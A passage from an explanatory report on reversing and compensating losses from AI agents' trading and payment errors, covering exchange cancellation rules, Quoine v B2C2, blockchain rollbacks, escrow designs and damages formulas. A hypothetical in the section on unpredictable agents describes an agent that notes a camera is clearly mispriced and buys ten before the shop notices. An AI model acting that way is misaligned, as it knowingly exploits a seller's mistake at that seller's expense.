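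The person responsible for the order also pays a $1,000 fee each time the exchange adjusts or cancels a trade. In the oil example, the adjustment saves the user $4,000, leaving them $3,000 better off after the fee if nobody makes a claim. For a smaller error, the correction could cost more than it saves, so a user should compare the cost with the saving before asking for one. Nasdaq's provisions on voiding a trade, by contrast, don't require anyone to compensate the other side.

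### Knight Capital and the London nickel trades

The price thresholds help little when software makes bad trades at ordinary prices, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. Its staff had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, where customer orders triggered an old function that kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Automated emails had warned of a problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

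Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's order. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the day's opening. Knight had to keep its other trades, and sold much of the unwanted position to Goldman Sachs at a discount. It needed a $400 million rescue within days and agreed to merge with a rival before the end of the year.

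That outcome was harsh, but there is a good argument for it. Knight's counterparties had traded at prices that anyone might have accepted, and many had made other trades as a result. Cancelling four million trades would have spread the loss from Knight, which caused it, to thousands of other firms.

The London Metal Exchange went much further on March 8, 2022, although the trades it cancelled had not been entered by mistake. Nickel had closed the previous day at about $48,000 a tonne, and overnight it rose above $100,000. Producers and banks that had bet on lower prices faced large demands for cash. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It believed that its clearing house would otherwise have to demand nearly $20 billion from members that day, and that several of them might fail.

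The cancellation took large profits from traders who had sold nickel at the high prices. The investment firm Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $472 million in total. The High Court in London dismissed their case in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in October 2024. The exchange's rules gave it wide power to cancel trades when it considered this appropriate. The judges held that it had used this power rationally and did not have to consult the traders who would lose money.

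Although the exchange won in court, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £9.2 million in March 2025 for weak controls. The exchange had not trained the junior staff on duty that night to recognise a disorderly market, and they had switched off price bands that would have slowed the rise.

The nickel case shows that a user's gains may also be reversed, even when the agent traded honestly. How safe those gains are depends heavily on the exchange's rules, as a smaller exchange in Singapore learned when it cancelled trades without a rule that allowed it to.

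### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with a trade between two computer programs at an absurd price. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had argued that a mistake undid a contract made by trading algorithms. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, an English market maker, traded there with software that needed very little human involvement. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

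1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No alarm went off, because the alert for this kind of failure was disabled.
2. Quoine's program had accounted for about 98% of market-making trades on the exchange. As traders used up the existing orders, few were left.
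3. On April 19, the exchange's system calculated from these few orders that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It fell back on one that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written in for this situation, which was 10 bitcoin for each ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

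The programs then made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, and received 3,092 bitcoin. Most of that came from a customer called Pulsar, which was charged about 3,000 bitcoin when it had only about 13.5. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries in the accounts.

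Boonen's fallback price was much like the stub quotes of 2010. American exchanges had cancelled trades at such prices under their written rules, but under Quoine's terms, filling an order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial, and four of the five appeal judges agreed.

Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The majority held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had put it online without telling customers that their terms had changed. They added that the statement wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because it dealt with a system producing a price that the customer hadn't entered, and both programs here had done what they were built to do. Quoine also asked the court to read in an unwritten power to cancel abnormal trades, but the judges could not add a term that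 contradicted the word "irreversible".

Quoine's main defence was that the contracts were void because its two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one side makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under a more flexible rule from equity, the branch of law concerned with fairness, if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

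Neither rule was easy to apply, because no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority said that a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer told it to. They therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

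Boonen passed the test. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running when orders ran out and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had cut it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the customers had made a mistake about the circumstances, by wrongly assuming that the exchange would work properly, and not about a term of the contracts.

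This also defeated a restitution claim, the kind a user can bring after a wrong payment. A person who receives money under a valid contract is entitled to keep it, so the court would first have had to find the contract void or set it aside.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the strict rule on mistake didn't apply but would have set the trades aside in equity. He thought it artificial to ask whether Boonen had foreseen, long before, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's email showed the answer, since the firm had recognised a breakdown at once. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that trading through them should not mean accepting the results of an obvious malfunction.

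The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check, and that a court should not add one afterwards. That is a fair point about risk, and Quoine could have written a proper cancellation rule. But Mance's answer is better on these facts, because B2C2 knew from the first morning that the price was a mistake, and nobody suggested that returning the bitcoin would have harmed B2C2 or anyone else. His approach is less convincing when a price is only 20% off, because reasonable traders might disagree about whether it was a mistake.

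The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* reported that Quoine would have to pay damages. Neither judgment set the amount, which was left for a later stage. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. At market prices, 3,092 bitcoin were worth about $3.7 million at the time of the trades, $12 million when he ruled in March 2019, and $30 million when the appeal ended in February 2020. B2C2's software had also sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and Mance noted that the prices of those sales could affect the damages. The section on calculating losses discusses which date to use.

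### When nobody can predict what the agent will do

The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, and it fits AI agents poorly. They looked at the programmer's mind because the program could only follow the programmer's rules, a reason that is much weaker for an agent that works out its own response. Most agents choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different actions. Even if a provider removed the randomness, its engineers couldn't say in advance how the agent would respond to an unfamiliar market.

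The ruling is unfavorable to a user whose agent overpays. An agent that accepts a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether has probably read the price correctly. The user's mistake was to assume that the agent would behave sensibly, much as Quoine's customers assumed that its exchange would work. The user might have a stronger case if the agent had exceeded a firm price limit they set, since the majority described traders as accepting what their algorithms did at least within "their programmed parameters". Even then, the seller could argue that it reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

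The harder case is an agent that profits from someone else's mistake. Suppose an agent sees a $4,000 camera on sale for $40, writes in its log that the price must be an error, and buys ten before the shop notices. A Singapore court could treat the contract as void if a human buyer had done this. But if only human knowledge counts, and nobody at the deployer had seen the log, the deployer could keep the cameras because it had relied on software to spot the error.

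Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had made a similar objection about automated trading in general. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, and that knowledge gained while the program was running also counts. On that approach, a court would probably treat a deployer as knowing of the mistake if it learns that its agent regularly buys mispriced goods and leaves it running to profit from them. It might treat a deployer that avoids looking at the logs the same way, because the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. The approach still doesn't cover a deployer that honestly didn't know about the mistakes.

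A court could close the gap by treating what the agent wrote as the deployer's own knowledge. The trial judge left room for something like this when he said the law would develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But the court would then rely on the agent's own account, which is as uncertain here as it was in the PocketOS case. Mance's test is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't require a court to find that the machine has a mind. The court would only have to decide whether a reasonable trader who knew the facts would have seen an obvious mistake.

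### Error accounts

A broker can correct a client's trade without asking the exchange or the counterparty for anything. The broker moves the wrong trade into its own error account and gives the client the trade they should have had. The original trade still stands for the counterparty, which usually never hears about the mistake.

In the earlier example, an agent bought 1,000 shares instead of 100, at £50 each. The firm responsible takes the 900 unwanted shares into its error account at £50 each, so the user gets £45,000 back and keeps the 100 shares they asked for. If the firm then sells the 900 shares at £48, it bears the £1,800 loss. If the agent had instead failed to buy 100 shares at £50 and the price had risen to £53, the firm could buy them at £53, sell them to the user at £50, and lose £300.

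An error account also puts the risk of waiting on the firm. This gives the firm a good reason to sell quickly, although it may be tempted to hold the shares if it thinks the price will rise. The later section on profits discusses whether the firm may keep a profit if the shares go up.

A deployer can't assume that the user's broker will do this. Brokers use error accounts mainly for their own mistakes, and a broker that received an order for 1,000 shares and bought 1,000 has made no mistake. The deployer would need to arrange an account in advance and fund it with its own money, or pay the user the same amount in cash. It might also need a financial licence to take over clients' trades.

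Firms can also abuse error accounts. A dishonest firm could call a client's profitable trade an error and take it, or push its own losing trade onto a client and claim the client ordered it. Each transfer should therefore have the minimum record described earlier and approval from someone who didn't make the trade.

The account also needs a limit that can stop the software. Knight's unexplained positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. Nobody had connected that limit to the system that sent the orders, so the orders continued while the positions grew to billions of dollars.

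## Rolling back a cryptocurrency ledger

A stock exchange can cancel a trade because it runs the market and keeps the records. Most blockchains have no company in that position. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, which normally reduce a balance only when whoever controls it signs an instruction. So after the Lobstar Wilde transfer, only the stranger who received the tokens could send them back.

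### Why a confirmed transfer has no refund

A typical transfer goes through four steps:

1. The agent's wallet signs the instruction with a private key, a secret number that controls the balance.
2. Computers on the network check the signature and the balance. They don't check whether the user wanted the payment.
3. One of them adds the transfer to a block, which is a batch of transactions.
4. Other blocks build on that one until the network treats the transfer as final.

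A Bitcoin payment becomes harder to reverse as more blocks are added after it, and many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before treating it as final. Ethereum normally finalizes a block within about 15 minutes. After that, the network could replace the block only if people holding at least a third of the ether deposited as security broke the rules and risked losing their deposits.

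Before a payment is final, the block that contains it can drop out of the ledger by accident. THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains, paid out twice on the same deposit after Ethereum replaced a single block, according to *THORChain reabre 10 de 13 cadenas tras el bug de reembolso* (Maldonado, 2026). An agent that delivers goods or makes a second payment should therefore wait until the first payment is final.

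Once a transfer is final, there are four ways to undo its effect:

- The recipient can sign a new transfer that returns the money, either voluntarily or because a court orders it.
- The company that issues a token can freeze it. Circle and Tether, which issue the largest stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth a dollar), both have this power. A freeze only stops the money moving, but Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim.
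- Some tokens give an administrator the power to make a reversing transfer without the holder's signature. Solana lets a token's creator build this in. Bitcoin and ether have no such administrator.
- The people who run the network can agree to change the record itself, for example by restoring an earlier state.

### Why a rollback harms people with no part in the error

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 coins to a stranger by mistake at 12:05. At 12:10, Ana pays Ben 300 coins for a bicycle and rides away on it. At 12:30, the network restores the balances it had at noon.

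| | Noon | 12:10 | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stranger | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ana | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Ben | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The user has recovered everything, but Ben has lost both the bicycle and the money. If Ben kept a copy of Ana's signed transfer, he may be able to submit it again. That won't work if Ana has already spent the 300 coins, or if she only had them because of another payment that the rollback erased.

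Transfers between blockchains cause a different problem. They usually go through a bridge, a service that locks coins on one chain and releases matching coins on another. If Ana moved her 300 coins to Ethereum at 12:10, the rollback would return them to her on the first chain while she kept the matching coins on Ethereum. She would have 600 coins, and the bridge would be 300 short. If she had moved coins from Ethereum instead, the rollback would erase the matching coins, and she would have nothing on either chain until the bridge released her original coins.

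### Five repairs compared

| Case | Loss | Repair | Who decided | Who bore the cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether, roughly $50 million | Moved the fund's ether to a refund contract | Miners and others who chose to run the new software | The attacker, and some exchanges after the network split |
| Flow, December 2025 | $3.9 million | Destroyed counterfeit tokens and kept the transaction history | Validators and a governance council | Holders of 1,060 restricted accounts, most of them not the attacker's |
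| Paradex, January 2026 | Wrongly closed positions | Rollback, then $650,000 in refunds | Paradex | Traders whose open orders it cancelled, and Paradex itself |
| Bithumb, February 2026 | 1,788 bitcoin sold, and a price crash | Corrected its internal accounts and paid compensation | Bithumb | Mainly Bithumb |
| Cronos, August 2026 | $120.4 million | Rollback | Validators | Everyone who had used the chain in the previous 1 hour 54 minutes |

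The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. It raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, according to a 2017 SEC report. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the program to divert 3.6 million ether. The fund's code stopped the attacker from moving the money for 27 days, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

In July, Ethereum's developers released software that moved the fund's ether, including the attacker's share, to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% supported the change, but voters held only a small fraction of all ether. This fork left other people's transfers in place, so it would not have reversed Ana's payment to Ben, even though it is often called a rollback.

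Opponents mainly argued that the attacker had only done what the program allowed, and that a network that rewrites one result might rewrite others. They kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. The split also let people copy a transfer from one chain to the other, and some exchanges lost coins that way before they separated the two.

On December 26, 2025, Pacific time, an attacker began counterfeiting tokens on Flow, a smaller blockchain, by exploiting a fault that let a program copy them. Validators, the computers that approve new blocks, halted the network about six hours later. The initial plan was a real rollback to a checkpoint from before the attack. Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, objected publicly that nobody had consulted his firm and that a rollback could do more damage than the attack.

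Flow dropped its proposal to roll back the ledger after consulting exchanges and bridges. The validators instead gave a council temporary power to remove counterfeit tokens from accounts and destroy them. Flow (2026) explained that keeping the history avoided mismatches with companies and blockchains that held their own records, and promised to distinguish proposals from final decisions in future.

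The narrower repair was the better choice because a rollback would have gained little. The $3.9 million had already moved to other blockchains, where neither plan could recover it, and most of what remained was counterfeit tokens that investigators could identify. The repair still affected innocent people. Flow restricted 1,060 accounts, most of which had received counterfeit tokens by trading on exchanges, though it released many of them within a day of reopening.

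Cronos, a blockchain linked to the exchange Crypto.com, had much more to gain from a rollback. On August 30, 2026, an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from the lending service Tectonic. Cronos's validators discarded 10,961 blocks, which reversed about $111.2 million of the loss. The remaining $9.19 million had already left the chain, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

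Cronos defended the rollback by comparing it with restarting the chain and leaving the attacker in control of the borrowed assets. But the DAO fork had already shown a third option, moving only the disputed balances. That might have been harder to do on Cronos, where the attacker's trades had distorted a market other people were using. Still, anyone proposing a rollback should have to explain why a narrower correction would not work.

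Who has the power to order a rollback also matters. Cronos Network (2026) called the halt a "validator-consensus emergency action". In *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, White pointed out that the chain has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. In *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, Daodu (2026) argued that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist rollbacks because nobody could realistically coordinate thousands of independent operators. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for a rollback of Ethereum, but it did not happen. A user whose agent loses $1,000 on either network should assume that nobody will roll back the ledger.

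Paradex, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, caused its own loss when planned maintenance went wrong on January 19, 2026. According to a CoinDesk report copied on cryptonewz (2026), a faulty database change sent the price of bitcoin on the exchange to zero and set off mass liquidations, in which the exchange closes the positions of traders who seem unable to cover their losses. Paradex later explained, in a statement carried by Binance, that the fault had reset its funding indices to zero. These indices track regular payments between traders on opposite sides of a bet, so the reset produced false profits and losses.

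Paradex restored an earlier block and cancelled all open orders except those set to take a profit or limit a loss. It then refunded $650,000 to about 200 users, which suggests that the rollback had not repaired all the harm. Restoring old balances also doesn't account for the loss to a trader whose cancelled order would have made money afterwards.

### Bithumb's correction of its own accounts

On the evening of February 6, 2026, an employee of the South Korean exchange Bithumb entered the prizes for a promotion in bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth around $43 billion and more than 14 times the bitcoin it held. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explains that this was possible because customers' balances are only numbers in the exchange's internal records. Lee (2026), in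 *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, put the number of recipients at 249, though some reports gave 695.

Bithumb could fix the error without agreement from Bitcoin's miners because the error was in its own records. Financial News (2026) reported that Bithumb blocked trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts and recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin the same day by adjusting the figures. Customers had already sold the other 1,788 bitcoin, worth about $124 million, and Bithumb made up that amount from its own assets.

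The sales had also pushed the price on Bithumb down by about 15%, and other customers had sold as it fell. According to the notice that Bloomingbit published, Bithumb offered customers who sold at low prices between 7:30 and 7:45 p.m. the full price difference plus 10%. For example, a customer who sold a tenth of a bitcoin at 82 million won per coin when the reference price was 95 million would be short 1.3 million won and would receive 1.43 million. If they promptly bought back at the reference price, they would come out slightly ahead.

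Everyone using the service during those 15 minutes was also due 20,000 won. Lee reported that Bithumb had paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in total.

Four recipients refused to return what they had made, and Bithumb sued them. The head of South Korea's financial supervisor had said that recipients should in principle return the same assets (홍, 2026, *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*). But in at least one case, a Seoul court ordered the user to hand over the sale proceeds (The Block, 2026, *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error*). By late November, Bithumb had won three of the cases with no further appeal possible. The court will rule on the largest, for about 430 million won, on January 19, 2027 (박, 2026, *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*).

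The Bithumb case is a good model for a deployer that keeps users' balances in its own database. Such a deployer can correct its entries quickly, leave honest trades in place and compensate the people the error harmed. But a dishonest operator could abuse this power, as a broker can abuse an error account, so each correction needs a record that outsiders can check. South Korea's Financial Services Commission said in *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) that planned legislation would make exchanges strictly liable for users' losses from data-processing errors.

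### Reversible tokens and refunds for agents' payments

Several proposals would make individual payments reversible, so that nobody has to rewrite a ledger. In 2022, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed reversible versions of Ethereum's two main token standards. For a short period after a transfer, the sender could ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. If the judges approved the freeze, they would hear both sides and then either return the tokens or release them. The freeze could also cover tokens that the recipient had already passed on.

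That last feature protects victims, but it also means a shop can't be sure of keeping tokens it received an hour ago, even from an honest customer. The shop would have to wait for the period to end or accept the risk. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, acknowledged this conflict in September 2025, telling the Financial Times that the company was considering whether transactions could be reversible but still wanted settlement to be final.

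Escrow avoids the need for a rollback by holding the money before the seller receives it. Refund Protocol, a design Circle's researchers published in April 2025, holds the buyer's stablecoins in a contract for a set time. An arbiter can release them to the seller or refund the buyer but can't send them anywhere else. Coinbase and Shopify introduced a similar system that June, modelled on card payments. The merchant collects the money when ready to fulfil the order, and the buyer can take it back if the merchant hasn't collected it by the deadline.

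x402, which Coinbase launched in 2025, is a payment method that suits software agents. When an agent asks a website for a paid item, such as a dataset, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and the site checks it and supplies the item. Coinbase's 2025 documentation described payments under the basic scheme as irreversible. A refund was a new payment that the seller chose to make, although the documentation suggested that later versions could add escrow.

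Sellers have good reasons to want payments to be final. A buyer can't return a dataset after reading it, and arguing over a one-cent purchase would cost more than the purchase. Waiting for payment costs little by itself. A shop that sells $100,000 of goods a day and waits three days for its money has $300,000 tied up. At 6% interest, that costs $18,000 a year, or about 0.05% of its sales. The larger costs are false claims, arbiters' fees and the risk that a small shop runs out of cash while it waits.

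Escrow also helps less with agents' mistakes than with dishonest sellers. A shop that delivered what the agent ordered has a strong case for keeping the money, as it would in a chargeback dispute, so escrow helps only if the user notices the error before the shop ships the goods.

The case for a reversal period is strongest when the recipient has given nothing in return. A 24-hour period would have given Pash time to recover the Lobstar Wilde tokens, and the stranger would have lost only a windfall. A payment system could therefore make gifts and transfers to new recipients reversible for a day, use escrow for expensive goods, and keep small purchases of data final. However, gifts and purchases look the same on a blockchain unless the payment carries a record of its purpose, and a dishonest buyer could label a purchase as a gift.

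## Calculating the loss that reversal leaves

When no more of an agent's error can be reversed, someone has to pay for the remaining loss. The calculation compares what the harmed party has now with what they would have had without the error, or with what the deployer promised them if that was better.

### The formula

The work has six steps:

1. Fix the error date, which is when the agent first departed from its instruction, not when someone noticed.
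2. Write down what carrying out the instruction properly would have meant, using the user's own words.
3. Work out what the user would hold if the agent had done that.
4. Choose a valuation date, and value both the actual and the counterfactual holdings on it.
5. Add fees and taxes that the error caused. Subtract benefits, avoidable losses, and losses that the deployer had no duty to prevent.
6. Add interest from the valuation date until payment.

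As a formula:

payment = (C − A + F + X − B − M − S) × (1 + r × t)

- C is the value of what the user would have held.
- A is the value of what the user does hold, including everything that reversal returned.
- F is the fees caused by the error that A does not already reflect.
- X is the extra tax caused by the error, less any tax it saved.
- B is any benefit from the error that is not already in A, such as a dividend paid into another account.
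- M is the part of the loss that the user could reasonably have avoided.
- S is the part that falls outside the deployer's duty.
- r is the yearly interest rate, and t is the number of years from the valuation date to payment.

Suppose a user tells an agent to put $20,000 into an index fund, and it buys one company's shares instead. The user finds out on June 1, when the shares are worth $16,500, but for no good reason waits a week and sells them for $16,000. The fund would have been worth $21,000 on both days. The purchase also caused a $40 overdraft fee, and the shares paid a $300 dividend into the user's bank account. With no tax effect, the loss is $21,000 − $16,000 + $40 − $300, minus the $500 the user lost by waiting, or $4,240. If the deployer pays six months later, interest at 5% a year adds $106.

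Each item should be counted only once. A commission that the broker took out of the account has already reduced A, so it doesn't belong in F. C includes the fund's growth up to the valuation date, so adding interest for the same period would pay the user twice. If the sum in brackets is negative, the deployer owes no compensation.

The error date matters because losses from before it are not part of the claim. *Schultz v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, decided by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in 1983, concerned a broker accused of closing a customer's two pork belly futures contracts without permission. A hearing officer awarded the customer $3,436.60, his account balance before the sale. But that balance left out losses on the open contracts, which had already reduced the account's real worth to less than $500. The broker's act could not have caused those earlier losses.

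### Which date's price to use

The main American rule on valuation dates comes from *Galigher v. Jones*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1889. In November 1878, Jones, a Salt Lake City stockbroker, sold 600 of Galigher's mining shares for $1.25 each without permission. The shares' highest price was $2 in December, $3.10 in January and $5.50 in February.

Using the price on the day of the sale would have given Galigher nothing beyond the sale proceeds. Any broker could then have sold a client's shares at a bad moment without owing compensation. An older English rule used the highest price up to the trial, which could be years away, so the client could have speculated at the broker's expense. The U.S. Supreme Court instead chose the highest price up to a reasonable time after the owner learned of the sale, long enough to buy replacements. Galigher could have replaced his shares before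 February, so he was entitled to $3.10 a share, or $1,110 more in total than Jones had sold them for.

In *Schultz*, the Second Circuit applied a narrower version. Price peaks between the sale and the owner's discovery of it don't count, because an owner who had wanted to sell at one of them would have found out that the shares were gone. The shares are therefore worth whichever is higher:

- their price when the wrongdoer sold them;
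- their highest price between the owner's discovery and the end of a reasonable replacement period.

Suppose an agent wrongly sells 100 shares at $50 and the user keeps the $5,000. The price is $55 when the user finds out, peaks at $62 during the replacement period, and has reached $90 by the trial.

| Price used | Extra owed on 100 shares |
|---|---|
| $50, on the day of the sale | $0 |
| $55, when the user found out | $500 |
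| $62, the peak in the replacement period | $1,200 |
| $90, at the trial | $4,000 |

Under *Schultz* the deployer owes $1,200. This is generous, since few people sell or buy at exactly the peak, and a user who acted at once could have replaced the shares for $500. The best defence of the rule is that the agent took away the user's choice of when to sell, so the deployer should bear the uncertainty about when the user would have sold. That defence does not cover the rise from $62 to $90, because by then the user could have bought the shares back and chose not to.

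The user doesn't have to buy the assets back to claim for the loss. As the court pointed out, the price might jump for a day and then fall for months, and forcing the owner to buy into a falling market would increase the loss.

How long is reasonable depends on the case. *Schultz* cites an earlier decision that allowed investors between 9 and 17 days after they learned the truth about a misleading press release. A user with a trading app can replace ordinary shares in minutes, so a court might now allow only a few days. It should allow longer if the user has to raise money first, or if the deployer is still disputing whether anything went wrong.

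Bankruptcy can replace all these dates with the filing date, because the US Bankruptcy Code values claims in dollars as of that day. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed on November 11, 2022, when prices were very low, and the court valued a bitcoin at about $16,871. Customers with smaller claims began to receive payment in February 2025, at about 119% of that value, including interest of 9% a year. A customer owed one bitcoin therefore got about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost around $95,000.

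Many customers objected that they had deposited coins, not dollars, but the common date is used to divide a limited pool of assets. If bitcoin holders could have claimed at the later price, they would have received more of the pool, and customers who had held dollars would have received less. A user whose deployer owes them coins or shares faces the same risk if the deployer goes bankrupt before returning them, unless the deployer kept them separate as the user's property.

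### What the account would otherwise have earned

If an agent has mismanaged a whole account for months, the valuation date doesn't help much in calculating the loss, because there may be no particular asset that the user would otherwise have held. Courts often use a market index instead. In the Second Circuit case *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon & Co* (1980), an adviser had fraudulently mismanaged David Rolf's account. Rolf's broker privately thought many of the adviser's purchases were junk, but kept assuring Rolf that they were fine.

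The court had earlier told the trial judge to take the fall in the account's value and reduce it by the percentage that the market had fallen. In 1980 it accepted that this was a mistake. Suppose an account falls from $1,000 to $600 while the index falls by 10%. The old method reduces the $400 loss by 10%, to $360. But without the fraud the account would have fallen to $900 anyway, so the fraud cost only $300. The corrected formula is:

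loss = starting value × (1 + change in the index) − final value

The choice of index can matter more than the formula. The trial judge valued Rolf's portfolio at $597,141 in January 1970 and $211,130 a year later. He used an index of low-priced stocks, which had fallen 7.5%. Rolf wanted an index of industrial companies, which had risen 9.79%. With the corrected formula, the judge's index gives a loss of about $341,000 and Rolf's gives about $444,000. The appeals court allowed the judge's choice because most of Rolf's shares had cost $10 or less. It also moved the starting date back to July 1969 and told the judge to consider whether that changed the best index.

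An index can be used to estimate the loss even though the user's account would never have matched it exactly. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted such an estimate in *Miley v. Oppenheimer & Company, Inc* (1981), a case of churning, where a broker trades too often in order to earn commissions. The court acknowledged that the account could have been run legitimately in countless ways, each producing a different value. It still preferred an estimate to awarding nothing for the fall in value, which would have treated every trade as proper, or awarding the whole fall, which would have treated every trade as improper. Lila Miley recovered both the excess commissions and the part of her account's fall that exceeded the market's, because the two were separate losses.

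The Fifth Circuit also praised the trial judge's jury instruction, which seems to have used a version of the *Rolf* formula that the New York court had withdrawn eleven weeks earlier. A deployer copying a formula from a case should test it on simple numbers first.

Courts may be less willing to use an index to show profits than to reduce a loss. FindLaw's *S & P Index Too Speculative To Prove Lost Profits* describes a New York federal court that refused to let an investor use the S&P 500 to calculate the gains he missed because of bad advice. A user will have a better argument if the instruction named the index or the account had followed it closely before the error.

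A deployer's unaffected accounts may be a better benchmark than any published index. If the same agent runs hundreds of accounts under similar instructions and an error affects only some of them, the others show roughly what the affected accounts would have earned. The comparison works only if the accounts had similar holdings and risk limits and the error did not affect the comparison accounts, even indirectly.

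### When nobody could sell at the quoted price

The Lobstar Wilde transfer showed that a large holding in a thin market sells for less than its quoted value and costs more to replace. The *Rolf* judge allowed for this when he valued 100,000 shares in a company called Delanair, which Rolf could not freely resell. The shares were worth $300,000 at the quoted price of $3, but he took off 20% and valued them at $240,000. He applied the same discount to their value a year later. If he had discounted only the later value, the calculation would have shown a loss even if the share price had not changed.

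Many small cryptocurrency tokens trade in automated pools, where the effect of a trade can be calculated exactly. In a common design, the pool holds tokens and dollars, and its program sets prices so that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 40 million tokens and $400,000, so the quoted price is one cent. At that price, 10 million tokens are worth $100,000. Ignoring fees:

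- selling 10 million tokens brings in $400,000 × 10 ÷ (40 + 10), or $80,000;
- buying 10 million tokens costs $400,000 × 10 ÷ (40 − 10), or about $133,000.

If an agent gave away 10 million of these tokens, the user's loss depends on what they would have done with the tokens, not on the quoted value of $100,000. A user who was about to sell lost $80,000. A user who would have kept them needs replacements, which might cost $133,000.

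Buying back quickly can narrow the gap. If the recipient has just sold all 10 million into the pool and nobody else has traded, buying them back costs $80,000 plus fees, because the purchase exactly undoes the sale. In a case like Lobstar Wilde's, a deployer that bought at once might therefore have paid little more than the recipient received. Once other buyers had pushed the price up, it would have paid much more. But a large replacement order may attract buyers who hope to sell to the deployer at a profit, so it is sometimes cheaper to agree on a cash sum instead.

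### How two investment firms repaid their clients

Two investment firms have had to estimate what clients lost because of faulty or altered trading software. One, AXA Rosenberg, managed money for institutions using a computer model that chose investments largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the model began using faulty code in April 2007. The code failed to convert between parts of the model that expressed risk in decimals and parts that used percentages. The model therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as those tied to an industry or country.

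An employee found the error in June 2009, but a senior official told staff to keep quiet about it. The firm fixed it that autumn and told clients only in April 2010. A consultancy, Cornerstone Research, then estimated the loss in three steps:

1. For each month, it estimated how much extra exposure to the shared risks the error might have given each account.
2. It estimated how that exposure had changed the month's return, and applied the change to the money in the account.
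3. It assumed that the account would have reinvested the difference, and carried it forward until the error ended.

For example, if the error cost a $10 million account 0.5% in one month, the account was short $50,000. If the account's proper return the next month was 2%, the shortfall grew to $51,000, plus whatever the error cost in that second month.

This method avoids guessing every share that the model would have bought. Within the same account, it also lets gains from the error in some months offset losses from it in others. The total came to $216,806,864 across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, and the firm agreed to pay all of it. It also paid a $25 million penalty to the government. The calculation stopped when the error ended in 2009, but clients were not due their money until 2011. The SEC order does not mention interest for the gap. Investors obtained another $65 million in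 a separate lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

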